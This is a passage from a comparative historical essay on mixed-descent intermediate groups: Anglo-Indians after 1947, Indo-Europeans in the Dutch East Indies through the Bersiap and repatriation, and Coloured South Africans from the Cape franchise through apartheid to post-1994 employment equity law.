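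The British had ranked people by descent, but the dividing line in 1947 was religion, and Anglo-Indians did not stand between Hindus and Muslims as they had between rulers and ruled. The British had also already agreed to leave, so attacking their helpers would have achieved little. Anglo-Indians had more to fear in earlier years. Daphne Pugh-Stemmer remembered Calcutta taxi drivers telling her aunts, who worked at the telephone exchange, to hide their white faces from crowds. During the "Quit India" revolt that began in 1942, nationalists attacked the services that employed Anglo-Indians, and by the end of 1943 they had destroyed or badly damaged 332 railway stations and 945 post and telegraph offices.

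McMenamin's later work makes it harder to attribute the sparing of Anglo-Indians to goodwill alone. In *Anglo-Indian Lives in the North West c.1930-1947* (2025), she argues that high-caste Hindus looked down on people of mixed descent as ritually polluting, while Muslims in the north-west were far more accepting. Yet her interviewees described Hindu and Sikh attackers sparing Anglo-Indians just as Muslim attackers did.

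Her sample supports only a limited conclusion. Most of the people she interviewed had emigrated to New Zealand and were recalling events from about 50 years earlier. The dead could not take part, and families who had lost someone may have settled elsewhere. She discusses the testimony of 18 people and counts the silence of the other 20 as confirmation, although some had lived far from the violence. The interviews therefore can't show how many Anglo-Indians died, or rule out scattered killings. But if mobs had hunted Anglo-Indians as they hunted Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims, at least some of these families would surely have known a victim. The evidence about train crews is the strongest, because killers could easily have reached them many times.

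### Emigration and the end of the nominated seats

*Quiting India* (Andrews, 2007) cites Anthony's estimate that 200,000 to 300,000 Anglo-Indians lived in India at independence. The 1941 census had counted only 140,422. Passing explains some of the difference, and Anthony had reason to estimate high. Andrews writes that by 2007 the number in India had fallen to less than half of Anthony's estimate, and that more Anglo-Indians may have been living abroad than in India.

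Anglo-Indians left India in three waves. Tens of thousands went to England soon after 1947. In the early 1960s many moved to Canada and Australia, because the government planned to replace English with Hindi as the national language and few Anglo-Indians knew Hindi well enough to work in it. From the 1970s others followed relatives who had settled abroad.

Andrews attributes the first wave partly to fear of reprisals, but fewer than half of McMenamin's interviewees considered leaving within a year of the massacres, and most gave work as their main reason for going. After the British left, Noelyne Graham's father, a police inspector in Allahabad, was posted to smaller and smaller towns. Two newly qualified doctors in Calcutta learned that they had no prospects in India, though both thought it natural that Anglo-Indian privileges should end. Families with money were the most likely to leave,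 which made things harder for those who stayed. In time emigration became customary, even without a crisis. A man who left Calcutta in the early 1970s told Andrews that he had wanted to be a journalist but trained as a teacher because it would make leaving easier.

The nominated seats outlasted the reserved jobs by 60 years. The constitution originally provided them for ten years, and parliament kept extending the term. In December 2019 parliament passed an amendment that extended the seats reserved for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two much larger disadvantaged groups, but let the Anglo-Indian nominations lapse in January 2020. The law minister said the 2011 census had found only 296 Anglo-Indians. Opposition members and Anglo-Indian groups rejected that number as absurdly low. In September 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to examine the amendment, but only as it affected the other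 two groups, because the Anglo-Indian nominations had already ended.

### Abandoned or targeted?

Mills describes Anglo-Indians in the last years of British rule as an abandoned group, and Anthony called his 1969 history of the community *Britain's Betrayal in India*. "Betrayal" fits what Britain did. Britain steered Anglo-Indians into a few services, made many of them bear arms against their neighbours as a condition of work, and left without securing their jobs or paying for their schools. It had also discouraged them from leaving India. In 1925 Lord Birkenhead, then secretary of state for India, told an Anglo-Indian delegation that their future lay there.

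"Abandoned" is less accurate about what followed, since Congress gave Anglo-Indians more than their own leader had expected, and Britain admitted many of those who chose to go. "Targeted" is true mainly of their jobs, which Indian politicians and job-seekers wanted for much the same reasons that African traders in Uganda wanted Asian shops. But an Anglo-Indian's main asset was usually a salaried post, which a mob could not loot. A government could transfer it to someone else by changing the entrance examination and waiting for the holder to retire.

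## Indo-Europeans in the Dutch East Indies

Dutch law was more generous than British law to people of mixed descent. In the colony that became Indonesia, people of mixed European and Indonesian descent called themselves Indo-Europeans. The law counted most of them as Europeans, so they came under the same courts and family law as the governor-general. By 1942 they made up most of the colony's legal Europeans. Over the next 15 years, Japan pressed them to live as Asians, Indonesian fighters attacked them as Dutch, and the Netherlands tried to keep some of them from moving there. They may come closest to being an intermediate caste that both sides rejected.

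### Who was a European?

An 1854 statute divided the colony's people into Europeans and natives. It grouped the Chinese and Arabs with the natives until a revision that took effect in 1920 gave them their own category, foreign Orientals. A person's category applied wherever they lived and determined which courts and family law they came under.

The category "European" included people who were not white. Japanese people belonged to it from 1899, and later so did anyone from a country whose family law rested on much the same principles as Dutch law. Officials were unsure how to classify immigrants from Turkey. Descendants of soldiers the Dutch had recruited in West Africa also counted as European, and Indonesians called them "black Dutchmen".

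A child of mixed descent was legally European if born in marriage to a European man or legally acknowledged by him. An unacknowledged child of an Indonesian mother took her native status, so a man who acknowledged only the first of his two sons could have one European son and one native son. Women took their husband's status, so an Indo-European woman who married an Indonesian became legally native.

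Natives and foreign Orientals could also ask the governor-general to grant them European status. Officials considered an applicant's Dutch, schooling, work and home life, and could reject someone merely for having a reputation for wrongdoing. Many successful applicants were Christians, but baptism was not enough. The colony had about 750,000 native Christians in the mid-1910s, and only several thousand people gained European status over the following years.

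### Rank and pay among legal equals

The law did not distinguish between Indo-Europeans and *totoks*, people of unmixed European descent, but Steijlen (2009), in *Het leven buiten de kampen*, mentions glass ceilings for Indo-Europeans. Many worked as clerks, railwaymen, plantation overseers and soldiers. Government pay scales in the 1920s set out three standards of living, native, intermediate and European, which roughly matched the jobs held by Indonesians, Indo-Europeans and recruits from the Netherlands.

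Upbringing could matter as much as ancestry. An Indo-European with a Dutch university degree might reach a senior post, while a poor one who spoke Malay at home lived much like his Indonesian neighbours. European status could hurt poor Indo-Europeans, because the colony barred Europeans from buying native farmland in order to protect Indonesian farmers. The ban closed off an obvious way to make a living for those without a salary. Indonesians with a Dutch education were also starting to compete for clerical work at lower pay.

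Some Indo-Europeans responded as Stonequist's theory of the marginal man predicts, by trying to lead the subordinate side. Ernest Douwes Dekker founded a party in 1912 that demanded independence for everyone who regarded the Indies as home, and the government banned it and exiled him. Many more joined the Indo-European Alliance, founded in 1919, which wanted equality with totoks and a secure place in a self-governing Indies still tied to the Netherlands. Indo-Europeans could gain European legal status, and having that status to lose probably helps explain why more of them chose the Alliance.

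### Outside the camps

When Japan conquered the colony in March 1942, European descent became a liability instead of an advantage. On Java, Japan interned totok men first, then totok women and children from late 1942, but left most Indo-Europeans outside the camps. There were too many of them to lock up easily, and Japan needed some to keep businesses running. On the other islands, where there were few Indo-Europeans, it interned most of them.

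Steijlen estimates that about 135,000 of 200,000 Indo-Europeans stayed out of the internment camps, which would leave 65,000 inside. Humphrey de la Croix, writing on a community history site, puts the number interned at only about 20,000. Prisoners of war may account for part of the difference, because many Indo-European men had served in the colonial army. Most Indo-Europeans stayed out of the camps on either estimate.

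The Japanese occupiers had to decide which Indo-Europeans had enough Indonesian ancestry to avoid internment. From April 1942 every European aged 17 or over had to register, at a cost of 150 guilders for a man and 80 for a woman, just after Japan had frozen their bank accounts. Registration was supposed to settle who went to a camp, but the local commander often decided as he pleased. A second registration in 1943 used eight categories and was just as arbitrary. Families searched for documents proving Indonesian ancestry, which some had spent years playing down, because an Indonesian grandmother could now keep them out of a camp.

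Exemption from internment was also unreliable. Indische Kamparchieven's *West Java*, a guide to the camps across Java, describes a second wave in part of Central Java in October 1943 that took mainly Indo-European women and children.

Life outside the camps was also hard. Most salaries and pensions had stopped, and people lived by selling their belongings, baking cakes or trading on the black market. By 1943 the poorest depended on soup kitchens. Steijlen tells of a 15-year-old girl who went to the Japanese military police and asked them to intern her. She thought that in a camp she would at least know who the enemy was, whereas outside any friendly neighbour might inform on her. The police told her they could hardly put a girl in a camp alone.

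Japan also demanded a change of allegiance. In January 1943 its army announced that Indo-Europeans could have the same position as Indonesians if they cooperated wholeheartedly, and that otherwise it would treat them like an enemy people. Six months later it told them to give up their delusion of racial superiority and live as Asians. The office set up to manage them was headed by P. F. Dahler, an Indo-European who had argued before the war for joining the Indonesians.

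In mid-1944 the Japanese occupiers required young Indo-Europeans to sign a declaration of loyalty. Youths in several cities refused to renounce their Dutch descent, and Steijlen counts 650 arrests in Batavia, now Jakarta, and 350 in Malang. Indische Kamparchieven instead lists about 600 men and boys from West Java in a Batavia prison and more than 700 from elsewhere on Java in a fort at Ngawi.

Hope of joining the dominant side, as in Degler's escape hatch, seems a poor explanation for this loyalty, since the Dutch were in camps and could offer these youths nothing. But many of the youths had a father or brother in a camp and probably expected the Dutch to return. The Indonesian side was not open to them either. Many Indonesians did not want Indo-Europeans to have any role in society, and young people from the two groups fought each other. A meeting to reconcile them in October 1944 ended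 without a handshake.

### The Bersiap

Japan surrendered on 15 August 1945, and two days later the nationalist leaders Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta declared Indonesia independent. The Netherlands refused to recognise the new republic but had no troops on Java to oppose it. The Allies had told the Japanese to keep order, but the Japanese commanders on Java withdrew to the mountains instead. The first British units landed on Java on 29 September with a few Dutch soldiers and officials, and many Indonesians correctly concluded that the Dutch meant to take the colony back.

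Young nationalists known as *pemuda*, many trained by Japan, formed militias and attacked people they associated with colonial rule. Dutch writers call the months up to March 1946 the Bersiap, after the militias' cry of "get ready". Captain and Sinke's *‘Hatred of foreign elements and their “accomplices”’* is the fullest recent account.

In Surabaya on 15 October, pemuda arrested about 3,300 Dutch men and boys and took some of them to the Simpang Club, which had admitted only white Dutch people before the war. They searched the prisoners and immediately killed anyone carrying money issued by the returning Dutch administration or wearing a pin in the Dutch colours. Between 40 and 50 Dutch and Indo-European prisoners probably died at the club. In Bandung six weeks later, pemuda dragged 33 people, 28 of them Indo-Europeans, from houses on an estate for retired colonial soldiers. The attackers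 killed between 80 and 120 refugees on the estate, some of them babies, 400 metres from a British post whose soldiers did not dare to intervene.

Indo-Europeans were especially exposed because they had been exempted from internment. They lived among Indonesians without walls or guards, while most totoks on Java were still in the camps.

The killings damaged the republic's case for international recognition, and Captain and Sinke found no evidence that its leaders ordered them. Sukarno's government interned many Indo-Europeans, partly to keep them alive. But it probably tolerated some violence to stay on good terms with the radicals, and it used the threat of violence as leverage. On 9 October Sukarno wrote to the British commander that preventing bloodshed would require the Allies to recognise that his government was actually in charge. Some local leaders went further. A man who took part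 in murdering a pharmacist's family in Semarang told Dutch interrogators that the head of a youth organisation had ordered the murders, though the man had an obvious motive to shift the blame.

A man named Hendricus, whose family stayed in Indonesia, told Inside Indonesia that people refused to sell food to anyone of Dutch descent. But villagers near Magelang secretly helped his mother because his father had been good to them.

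Some Indo-Europeans also committed violence. Former colonial soldiers of Indo-European, Moluccan and Dutch origin formed armed groups that rescued hundreds of families in Jakarta. Some of these groups killed Indonesian civilians, often with no direct cause. Regular colonial units opened fire so readily that the British commander removed them from the centre of Jakarta in October.

### How many died

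Estimates of deaths on the Dutch side, which include Indo-Europeans, differ by a factor of more than eight.

| Source | Deaths | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch official telegram, 1947 | 3,500 | Murdered Dutch people, 3,400 of them known by name |
| Herman Bussemaker, 2005 | 20,000 | 3,500 documented deaths, 14,000 people abducted or missing, and 2,500 extra deaths in Indonesian camps |
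| Robert Cribb, 2008 | Perhaps 25,000 | About 5,000 recorded deaths and 20,000 missing Indo-Europeans |
| William Frederick, 2012 | 25,000 to 30,000 | Deaths on Java and Sumatra through 1949, probably including Moluccans and others |
| Captain and Sinke, 2022 | Almost 6,000 | 3,723 registered deaths, 2,000 people still missing in 1949, and more than 125 deaths without a date |

The lowest and highest figures differ mainly because they count missing people differently. Bussemaker and Cribb added people the authorities had listed as missing soon after the war, when families had scattered and records were poor. Cribb acknowledged that many of them may have survived. Captain and Sinke instead compared lists from the War Graves Foundation, from the Dutch service that traced the dead, and from newspapers and other archives. They then added the 2,000 people the tracing service still listed as missing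 in December 1949, assuming that all of them had died.

Their count is part of Independence, decolonization, violence, and war in Indonesia, 1945-1950, a programme of three Dutch research institutes that reported in February 2022. It is the best available because no other count checks names across so many lists. It may still miss families who died together, because nobody was left to report them. It could also be too high, because the researchers could establish violence as the cause for only 1,344 of the 3,723 registered deaths, and the total includes soldiers. Even if all 6,000 had been Indo-Europeans, they would have made up about 3% of the prewar community. With Frederick's upper figure, the share would be up to 15%.

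Other groups lost more people, although the figures cover a longer period. A cautious estimate is that Indonesian violence killed 10,000 Chinese civilians on Java alone between 1945 and 1949, most of them probably after March 1946. *Do the Indonesians count* (Harinck, van Horn and Luttikhuis, 2017) reports 97,421 Indonesian deaths in Dutch military records for the whole war, and gives this as a minimum.

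Even the word "Bersiap" is disputed. In January 2022 the Rijksmuseum and its Indonesian guest curator, Bonnie Triyana, planned to drop it from an exhibition on the revolution. The plan led to legal proceedings against the museum and questions in parliament, as Captain and Sinke recount in *Epilogue*.

### Go-betweens or suspected supporters of the Dutch?

The attackers also targeted people who did not stand in the middle, which suggests that they did not hate Indo-Europeans simply for their intermediate position. They attacked Moluccans and Menadonese, peoples from the east of the archipelago who supplied many colonial soldiers, and Indonesian officials who had worked for the Dutch or the Japanese. Crowds sometimes marched such officials through the streets while beating empty kerosene tins. *Het geluid van geweld* (Captain and Sinke, 2022) describes this as a ritual that could take the place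 of physical violence. Wearing the wrong combination of colours or doing business with a Dutch person could be enough to mark someone as a traitor. At the Simpang Club, men searched prisoners for Dutch money and pins as signs of allegiance.

Attackers could also treat ancestry as proof of allegiance to the Dutch. In October 1945 Indonesian police in Kuningan, West Java, were moving 12 Indo-Europeans to an internment camp when a group seized the prisoners and displayed them in the market. According to a Dutch intelligence report, the attackers called Indo-Europeans the biggest enemy of the Indonesian people and blamed them for deaths in Batavia. A crowd then beat and stabbed the prisoners, and only a few reached the prison alive. Elsewhere attackers threw small children into wells, although children that young could hardly have been working for the Dutch.

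Moluccans suffered from the same reasoning. In Makassar, on Sulawesi, Moluccan colonial soldiers fired from a truck at Indonesians wearing the republic's colours. That night crowds killed dozens of Moluccan civilians, including relatives of Moluccans who were fighting for the republic.

The Chinese fit theories of middleman minorities better than Indo-Europeans do. In Pekalongan, in Central Java, bandits burned Chinese shops and seized Chinese rice mills in the same weeks that pemuda leaders helped kill more than 100 Indo-Europeans, Moluccans and Menadonese. Captain and Sinke think poverty, envy and ordinary crime also contributed to attacks on Indo-Europeans. But after three years of occupation many Indo-Europeans had little left to steal, so robbery alone is a poor explanation for their deaths.

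The military balance also affected how much violence Indo-Europeans faced. Australian troops reached the eastern islands sooner and in greater strength than British troops reached Java. On Ambon and New Guinea, where the Dutch side was dominant, hardly anyone attacked Indo-Europeans, and soldiers on the Dutch side committed most of the violence. Nationalism was also weaker there, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the troops.

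The Dutch attempt to return probably explains much of the contrast with Anglo-Indians during partition, when Britain was already leaving India. In Indonesia, a person loyal to the Dutch could be suspected of helping a returning army. The Allies encouraged that suspicion. According to Watson, their English-language documents called the people outside the camps "Inhabitants Friendly To Us".

### Choosing a country

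The Netherlands recognised Indonesian independence in December 1949, after four years of war and negotiation. Adult Indo-Europeans then had two years to choose Indonesian nationality, and those who did nothing stayed Dutch. Uganda later made most Asians apply for citizenship. Only a small minority of Indo-Europeans chose Indonesia. Some of them later found that employers and officials still regarded them as Dutch, and asked for their Dutch nationality back. The Dutch called them *spijtoptanten*, "those who regret their choice", and eventually admitted many of them.

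Most Indo-Europeans had never seen the Netherlands. *History Wars Indonesia* (2022) reports that 74% of the Dutch people in the colony's 1930 census had been born in the colony. As citizens they had a right to enter the Netherlands, but many could not afford the voyage without a government loan. In the early 1950s Dutch officials divided them into "Western-oriented" and "Eastern-oriented" people and discouraged the second group from coming, refusing many of them loans by arguing that they would never adapt to the Netherlands. The division was based on language, education and way of life, much as the colonial test for European status had been. Unlike Britain, which changed its law in 1968 to shut out its Asian citizens, the Netherlands limited entry by refusing loans.

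The policy softened as life in Indonesia became harder. In December 1957, during a dispute over western New Guinea, Indonesia took over Dutch companies and pushed most of the remaining Dutch nationals to leave. Others had settled in western New Guinea and had to move again when the Netherlands gave it up in 1962. About 300,000 people came to the Netherlands from Indonesia between 1945 and the late 1960s, most of them probably of mixed descent. Tens of thousands later moved on, many to the United States.

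The government housed many new arrivals in boarding houses and charged those with jobs a large part of their wages. Social workers taught women to cook Dutch food and keep a Dutch household budget. Employers often discounted colonial diplomas and experience, so a former manager might start again as a clerk. But the newcomers had citizenship, most spoke Dutch, and they arrived during a labour shortage. They found work quickly, and many married Dutch people. Officials who had predicted that the "Eastern-oriented" would never fit in were largely wrong, and later governments cited the migration as a model of integration.

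Many of the migrants remembered it less fondly, partly because the Netherlands had never paid colonial officials and soldiers their salaries for the years of Japanese occupation. The Dutch government argued that the debt had passed to Indonesia. In 2015, after most of these former employees had died, it agreed to pay €25,000 to each one who was still alive on 15 August that year, the 70th anniversary of Japan's surrender.

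## Coloured people in South Africa

Coloured people in South Africa lost much of their rank while white power was growing, whereas Indo-Europeans lost theirs when Dutch power collapsed. White governments reduced Coloured people's rights from the 1880s onwards, and most rapidly after 1948, when the National Party took office and introduced apartheid, its system of racial separation. These governments also wanted Coloured people as allies against the African majority. Few Coloured people had a second country to move to, so most were still in South Africa when that majority gained the vote in 1994.

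### Origins and a disputed name

In South Africa, "coloured" means a particular group, though elsewhere it was once a general word for black people. The group made up about 9% of the population for most of the twentieth century and numbered about 5 million in 2022. *Hope, fear, shame, frustration* (Adhikari 2002) traces the group's ancestry mainly to slaves at the Cape and to the Khoisan, the region's indigenous herders and hunters, with some European and other African ancestors. The slaves came from places as far apart as Indonesia, India, Madagascar and East Africa.

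These people began to merge while the Dutch still ruled the Cape, and merged faster after the slaves gained their freedom in 1838. Adhikari dates a distinct Coloured identity to the late nineteenth century, when mining transformed the economy and many Africans started arriving in the western Cape. People with a longer history in colonial society then had a reason to set themselves apart. They could claim better treatment than Africans because they were closer to Western culture and had some European ancestors.

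Adhikari therefore rejects both the idea that Coloured identity follows automatically from mixed ancestry and the idea that white rulers simply invented it. Jacobs (2007), in *Coloured Categories*, objects that the term "mixed race" presupposes two fixed races, black and white. Under apartheid, many opponents of the government refused the name "Coloured" or put it in quotation marks. Adhikari used to write it with a small "c" in protest, but later went back to the capital.

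Before apartheid, Coloured people with light skin could easily pass as white. Goldin's *The Coloured Labour Preference Policy* cites a 1936 estimate that 38% of the Cape's whites were of mixed descent. It also describes investigators for the Carnegie Commission's study of white poverty. They could not tell many poor whites from Coloured people, so they decided to count anyone who addressed them as *Baas*, or "master", as Coloured.

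### The voters' roll

The Cape Colony's 1853 constitution let men of any race vote if they occupied property worth £25 or earned £50 a year. The colony was then facing a rebellion that many Khoikhoi, the herders among the Khoisan, had joined. Its attorney general said he would rather meet a Khoikhoi man at the polls than in the wilds with a gun on his shoulder. The vote was thus partly a way to win over people who might otherwise fight.

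| Year | Change | Effect on Coloured voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 | The Cape raises the property requirement to £75 and adds a writing test | Fewer poor men qualify |
| 1910 | Four colonies unite as South Africa | Men keep the vote in the Cape but cannot sit in parliament |
| 1930 | White women get the vote | The influence of the Coloured vote falls by more than half |
| 1936 | Parliament moves the Cape's African voters to a separate roll | Coloured men stay on the common roll with whites |
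| 1956 | Parliament moves Coloured voters to a separate roll | They elect four white members |
| 1968 | Parliament abolishes those four seats | They have no representation in parliament |

J. B. M. Hertzog, prime minister from 1924, wanted to extend the vote to more Coloured men while taking it from Africans. He thought it would be foolish to drive Coloured people to side with white people's enemies. Abdullah Abdurahman, who led the main Coloured political organisation, refused to "sell the Natives' rights". James Ngojo of the African National Congress (ANC) warned in 1925 that Hertzog meant to disenfranchise Africans first and Coloured people afterwards. Later governments removed Africans from the common voters' roll, and then Coloured people.

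The National Party had a practical motive for removing Coloured voters, who could decide several Cape seats and mostly supported its opponents. But under the 1910 settlement, parliament could remove their vote only with a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. The government did not have that majority, so in 1951 it passed the law by ordinary majorities in each house. The country's highest court struck it down in 1952. Parliament then made itself a "High Court" with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down too.

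In 1955 the government enlarged the court to 11 judges for constitutional cases. It also enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, choosing the new senators in a way that favoured the ruling party. The government got its two-thirds majority in 1956, after the protection had delayed it by five years, and the enlarged court upheld the result.

### Apartheid classification

Separate rolls, schools and neighbourhoods required officials to decide who belonged where. The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) classified people into three groups. A white person was someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, excluding anyone who looked white but was generally accepted as Coloured. A "native" was someone who was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an aboriginal African people. A Coloured person was anyone who was neither white nor native. The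 Act relied heavily on other people's opinions, whereas classification under Dutch colonial law had depended on whether a European father acknowledged his child.

Magistrates kept a public list of how the state had classified local residents. Anyone could object to another person's classification by swearing a statement and paying a £10 deposit, which the state kept if the objection failed. A board of at least three people, chaired by a judge or magistrate, decided the matter. The person concerned could then appeal to the Supreme Court.

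At the end of 1961, the *Cape Times* reported that at least 20,000 people in the Cape Peninsula still did not know whether they were officially white or Coloured, according to the South African History Archive's page *An appalling "science"*. The interior minister had said in February 1958 that the act was removing uncertainty. In 1959 the government divided Coloured people into seven subgroups, including Cape Coloured, Malay, Griqua, Indian and Chinese. A judge later declared the definitions void because one person could fit several of them.

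A Mr Goliath, whom officials had classified as native, was one of the first people to win reclassification in court. Erasmus describes his 1956 appeal in *Negotiating racial boundaries*. The judge held that a man with mostly native "blood" was native even if he had lived all his life among Coloured people, spoke no African language and had a Coloured wife. But the judge held that the government had to prove its case, and that Goliath's appearance showed only that he had some African ancestry. In another appeal the same year, a judge decided that only a "full-blooded" native was native by descent, and that everyone else's classification depended on general acceptance.

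In 1972 a Mr Hughze unsuccessfully asked the court to recognise him as Coloured. He had two children with a Coloured woman who accepted him as Coloured, but she admitted that he spoke differently from her, and her brother said that he looked different. The judge treated both statements as evidence that Coloured people did not accept him.

People who wanted to be classified as white faced the most intrusive questions. The appeal board listed nine conditions, including that applicants live among white people, work as white people, mix socially with whites, speak like white people and break off contact with any relatives who were not unquestionably white. The judges refused to treat these conditions as requirements and preferred to consider a person's life as a whole.

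Erasmus found 38 reported appeals about racial boundaries between 1956 and 1974. Individuals won 28 of them, including 12 of the 17 about moving from Coloured to white and 9 of the 10 about moving from native to Coloured. They won 21 of 24 appeals before 1970, but only 7 of 14 afterwards. Parliament had meanwhile tightened the law. From 1962 people who freely admitted Coloured descent could not be classified as white, and from 1969 applicants had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The law reports printed only cases that set a precedent, and few families could afford a lawyer, so we can learn little from these figures about how ordinary applicants fared.

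### Preferred for jobs, removed from their homes

People classified as Coloured had advantages over those classified as African, especially in the Western Cape. In 1955 W. W. M. Eiselen, the official in charge of African affairs, announced a policy aimed at "the ultimate elimination of Natives from this region". Employers were to hire Coloured workers first, and Africans needed permits to stay. Between January 1959 and March 1962 the government expelled more than 18,000 African men and nearly 6,000 African women from the Cape Peninsula.

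Goldin sees the policy as an attempt to prevent a united opposition. After police shot African protesters at Sharpeville and Langa in 1960, the finance minister said the unrest showed that it was wrong to bring large numbers of Africans into areas where Coloured people were the natural workforce. Another minister called Coloured people "the allies of the whites in the struggle for South Africa". Marion Lacey argues instead that the mines wanted African workers from the Eastern Cape for themselves and pressed for the first controls in the 1920s. Goldin replies that the mines had wanted this for years, so it can't explain the timing of the controls. Goldin's view is better supported for the later decades, because ministers stated the political aim openly.

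Coloured people still ranked behind whites for jobs. In its first year the National Party government dismissed 1,696 African employees and gave 1,290 of their jobs to whites and 406 to Coloured people. Earlier laws had put most apprenticeships out of reach of Coloured school leavers by requiring more education than their schools offered. In 1970, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the labour minister let a Cape Town business employ Coloured workers on a separate floor, but only because it could not find whites.

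The policy also failed to keep Africans out. Employers complained that Coloured workers would not accept the wages and conditions of unskilled labour, and by about 1980 officials estimated that 60,000 Africans were working illegally in Cape Town, more than were working there legally. The state's favour clearly had not made most Coloured people prosperous either. Goldin calculated that over 90% of Coloured earners made less than the official poverty line, though the share of families in poverty may have been lower, because he counted individual earners rather than households.

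Coloured people also lost their homes to whites. The Group Areas Act of 1950 let the government reserve any district for one race. In 1966 it reserved District Six, a crowded, mostly Coloured neighbourhood next to the centre of Cape Town, for whites. Over about the next 15 years, officials moved about 60,000 people out, most of them to townships on the sandy Cape Flats, and bulldozed nearly everything except the churches and mosques. Few whites wanted to build there, and much of the land stayed empty. By 1984 the government had moved about 84,000 Coloured families and about 2,400 white families across the country under the act. Adhikari thinks Coloured people probably hated this law more than any other, because it broke up old communities and owners received very little compensation.

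The preference and the removals make sense together if the aim was to separate Coloured people from other groups rather than to win them over. H. F. Verwoerd, prime minister from 1958, regarded Coloured people as a nation in their own right and wanted them apart from both whites and Africans. Others in his party, especially in the Cape, thought whites needed allies more than separation.

### The three-chamber parliament

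The second view gained influence when P. W. Botha became prime minister in 1978. Botha wanted to bring Coloured Christians and anti-communists alongside whites "for the sake of civilisation and the security of the country". He would not put Coloured voters back on the common roll because he expected Africans to demand the same and outvote everyone else.

P. W. Botha's 1983 constitution gave whites a chamber of 178 members, Coloured people one of 85 and Indians one of 45. Each chamber handled its own group's schools, housing and welfare, while all three considered matters such as defence and taxation. If they disagreed, a council with a white majority could decide. Africans, who were about three-quarters of the population, had no chamber.

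The Labour Party, the largest Coloured party, said in 1981 that it would accept nothing less than direct representation in parliament for all South Africans. It joined Botha's parliament anyway, arguing that it could fight apartheid from inside, and won almost every seat in the August 1984 election. But only about 30% of registered Coloured voters, and perhaps a fifth of all eligible Coloured voters, took part. Botha did not treat the party's leader, Allan Hendrickse, as an equal partner. In 1987 Hendrickse, by then a cabinet member, swam at a whites-only beach in protest, and Botha made him apologise.

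Opponents of the new parliament wanted Coloured people to join Africans instead. From the late 1960s the Black Consciousness movement had used "Black" for everyone whom the law treated as inferior, including Coloured and Indian people. Many young people in Coloured townships joined the 1976 uprising that began among African students in Soweto. A government inquiry conceded that they had come to see the African as a "comrade in distress". According to the Camissa Museum's *race classification*, officials replaced "Bantu" with "Black" as the name for Africans alone from 1977. It interprets this as a move against the movement's broader use of the word.

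The United Democratic Front, an alliance of hundreds of anti-apartheid groups, started in 1983 in Mitchells Plain, one of the Coloured townships on the Cape Flats. It accepted people of every race and organised the boycott of the 1984 election. Many of its activists saw any talk of a Coloured identity as a concession to apartheid.

Low turnout shows that most Coloured people rejected Botha's offer, but not that they thought of themselves as Black. Goldin had made the same point two years earlier about boycotts of a previous Coloured council. People may reject a powerless institution without objecting to a separate identity, and some would have accepted an alliance with whites that gave them real power. Adhikari adds that even in the late 1980s only a fairly small, better-educated minority rejected the name "Coloured".

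### The 1994 election

In April 1994, in the first election open to all adults, the ANC won 63% of the national vote. In the Western Cape, where Coloured people were more than half the population, the National Party won 53% and the ANC 33%. Roughly two-thirds of Coloured voters seem to have chosen the National Party, which had taken their parents off the voters' roll and demolished District Six.

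Adhikari gives two main reasons. One is a long-standing hope of acceptance into white society, which he thinks other analysts underrated. The National Party had opened its membership to all races in 1990, and many Coloured people responded eagerly. They shared a language, Afrikaans, and often a church with the party's white supporters. In a 1993 interview that Adhikari quotes, a working-class Coloured woman said her people and white people had the same culture, and spoke of Africans with contempt. The hope of joining white society, which Degler also described in Brazil, had thus lasted through 40 years in which the law gave it almost no basis.

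The other reason is that Coloured voters feared African majority rule, a fear the National Party encouraged in its campaign. They had material reasons to worry too. The government had given up labour preference in the mid-1980s and stopped controlling African migration to the cities in 1986, so Coloured families in Cape Town faced more competition for jobs and housing. They could also expect an ANC government to put the poorest Africans first. Hope and fear are hard to separate because they led to the same vote, but fear explains the timing better, since in 1994 Coloured people had just lost the protection that set them above Africans.

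### Not white enough, then not black enough

Adhikari argues that Coloured identity changed surprisingly little between 1910 and 1994. He describes it through four emotions. Coloured people hoped to join the dominant society, feared falling to the position of Africans, were ashamed of their mixed descent because others despised it, and were frustrated because they were too few to change anything. He calls being too few to change anything marginality and considers it the most important of the four conditions, one that left the group at the mercy of whoever governed.

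Coloured leaders appealed to equality when they addressed whites, but organised separately from Africans to protect what advantages they had. Ben Kies, a radical teacher, complained in 1943 that the main Coloured teachers' league had accepted that Coloured children were unfit to learn beside white children but too good to learn beside African children.

Adhikari's *Not White Enough, Not Black Enough* (2005) takes its title from a complaint he reports was common after 1994, "First we were not white enough and now we are not black enough." He found the feeling widespread, but the two halves of the complaint describe very different situations. Apartheid law decided where Coloured people could live and whom they could marry, and nothing comparable has replaced it. His evidence comes mostly from newspapers and literature by educated Coloured writers, which are good evidence of what community leaders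 thought but weaker evidence that farm workers or factory hands felt the same throughout the century.

### Equality and politics since 1994

Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act in 1991, and the new constitution gave Coloured people the same vote and rights as everyone else. People from District Six could claim land or compensation, although many waited decades for a home there. The Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires larger employers to make their workforces more representative. It counts Africans, Coloured people and Indians together as "black people", as Black Consciousness had done.

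Coloured people are about 8% of the country's population but a much larger share of the Western Cape's. The prisons department based its racial targets on the national figures, and Coloured officers in the province missed promotions as a result. In October 2013 the Labour Court in Cape Town found the plan unlawful because it ignored the region's population (Rabkin-Naicker 2013). The Constitutional Court agreed on that point in 2016. But it also held that employers may turn down Coloured candidates, even though they belong to a favoured category, when their group already has more than its target share.

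A 2022 amendment lets the labour minister set targets for whole sectors of the economy. The Democratic Alliance (DA), a liberal party that has governed the Western Cape since 2009, challenged it in court. Legalbrief's *Judgment reserved in employment equity case* (2025) reports that the DA's lawyer argued in May 2025 that the targets discriminate especially against Coloured and Indian people in provinces where many of them live. The government replies that it wants fair representation for qualified people from all the groups that apartheid held back. In a separate case brought by two employers' groups, the Constitutional Court refused on 22 May 2026 to block the targets while the case continued. The court gave no opinion on whether the targets are constitutional, which the High Court still had to decide, according to the South African Government's *Minister Nomakhosazana Meth welcomes Constitutional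 Court dismissal of Part A* (2026).

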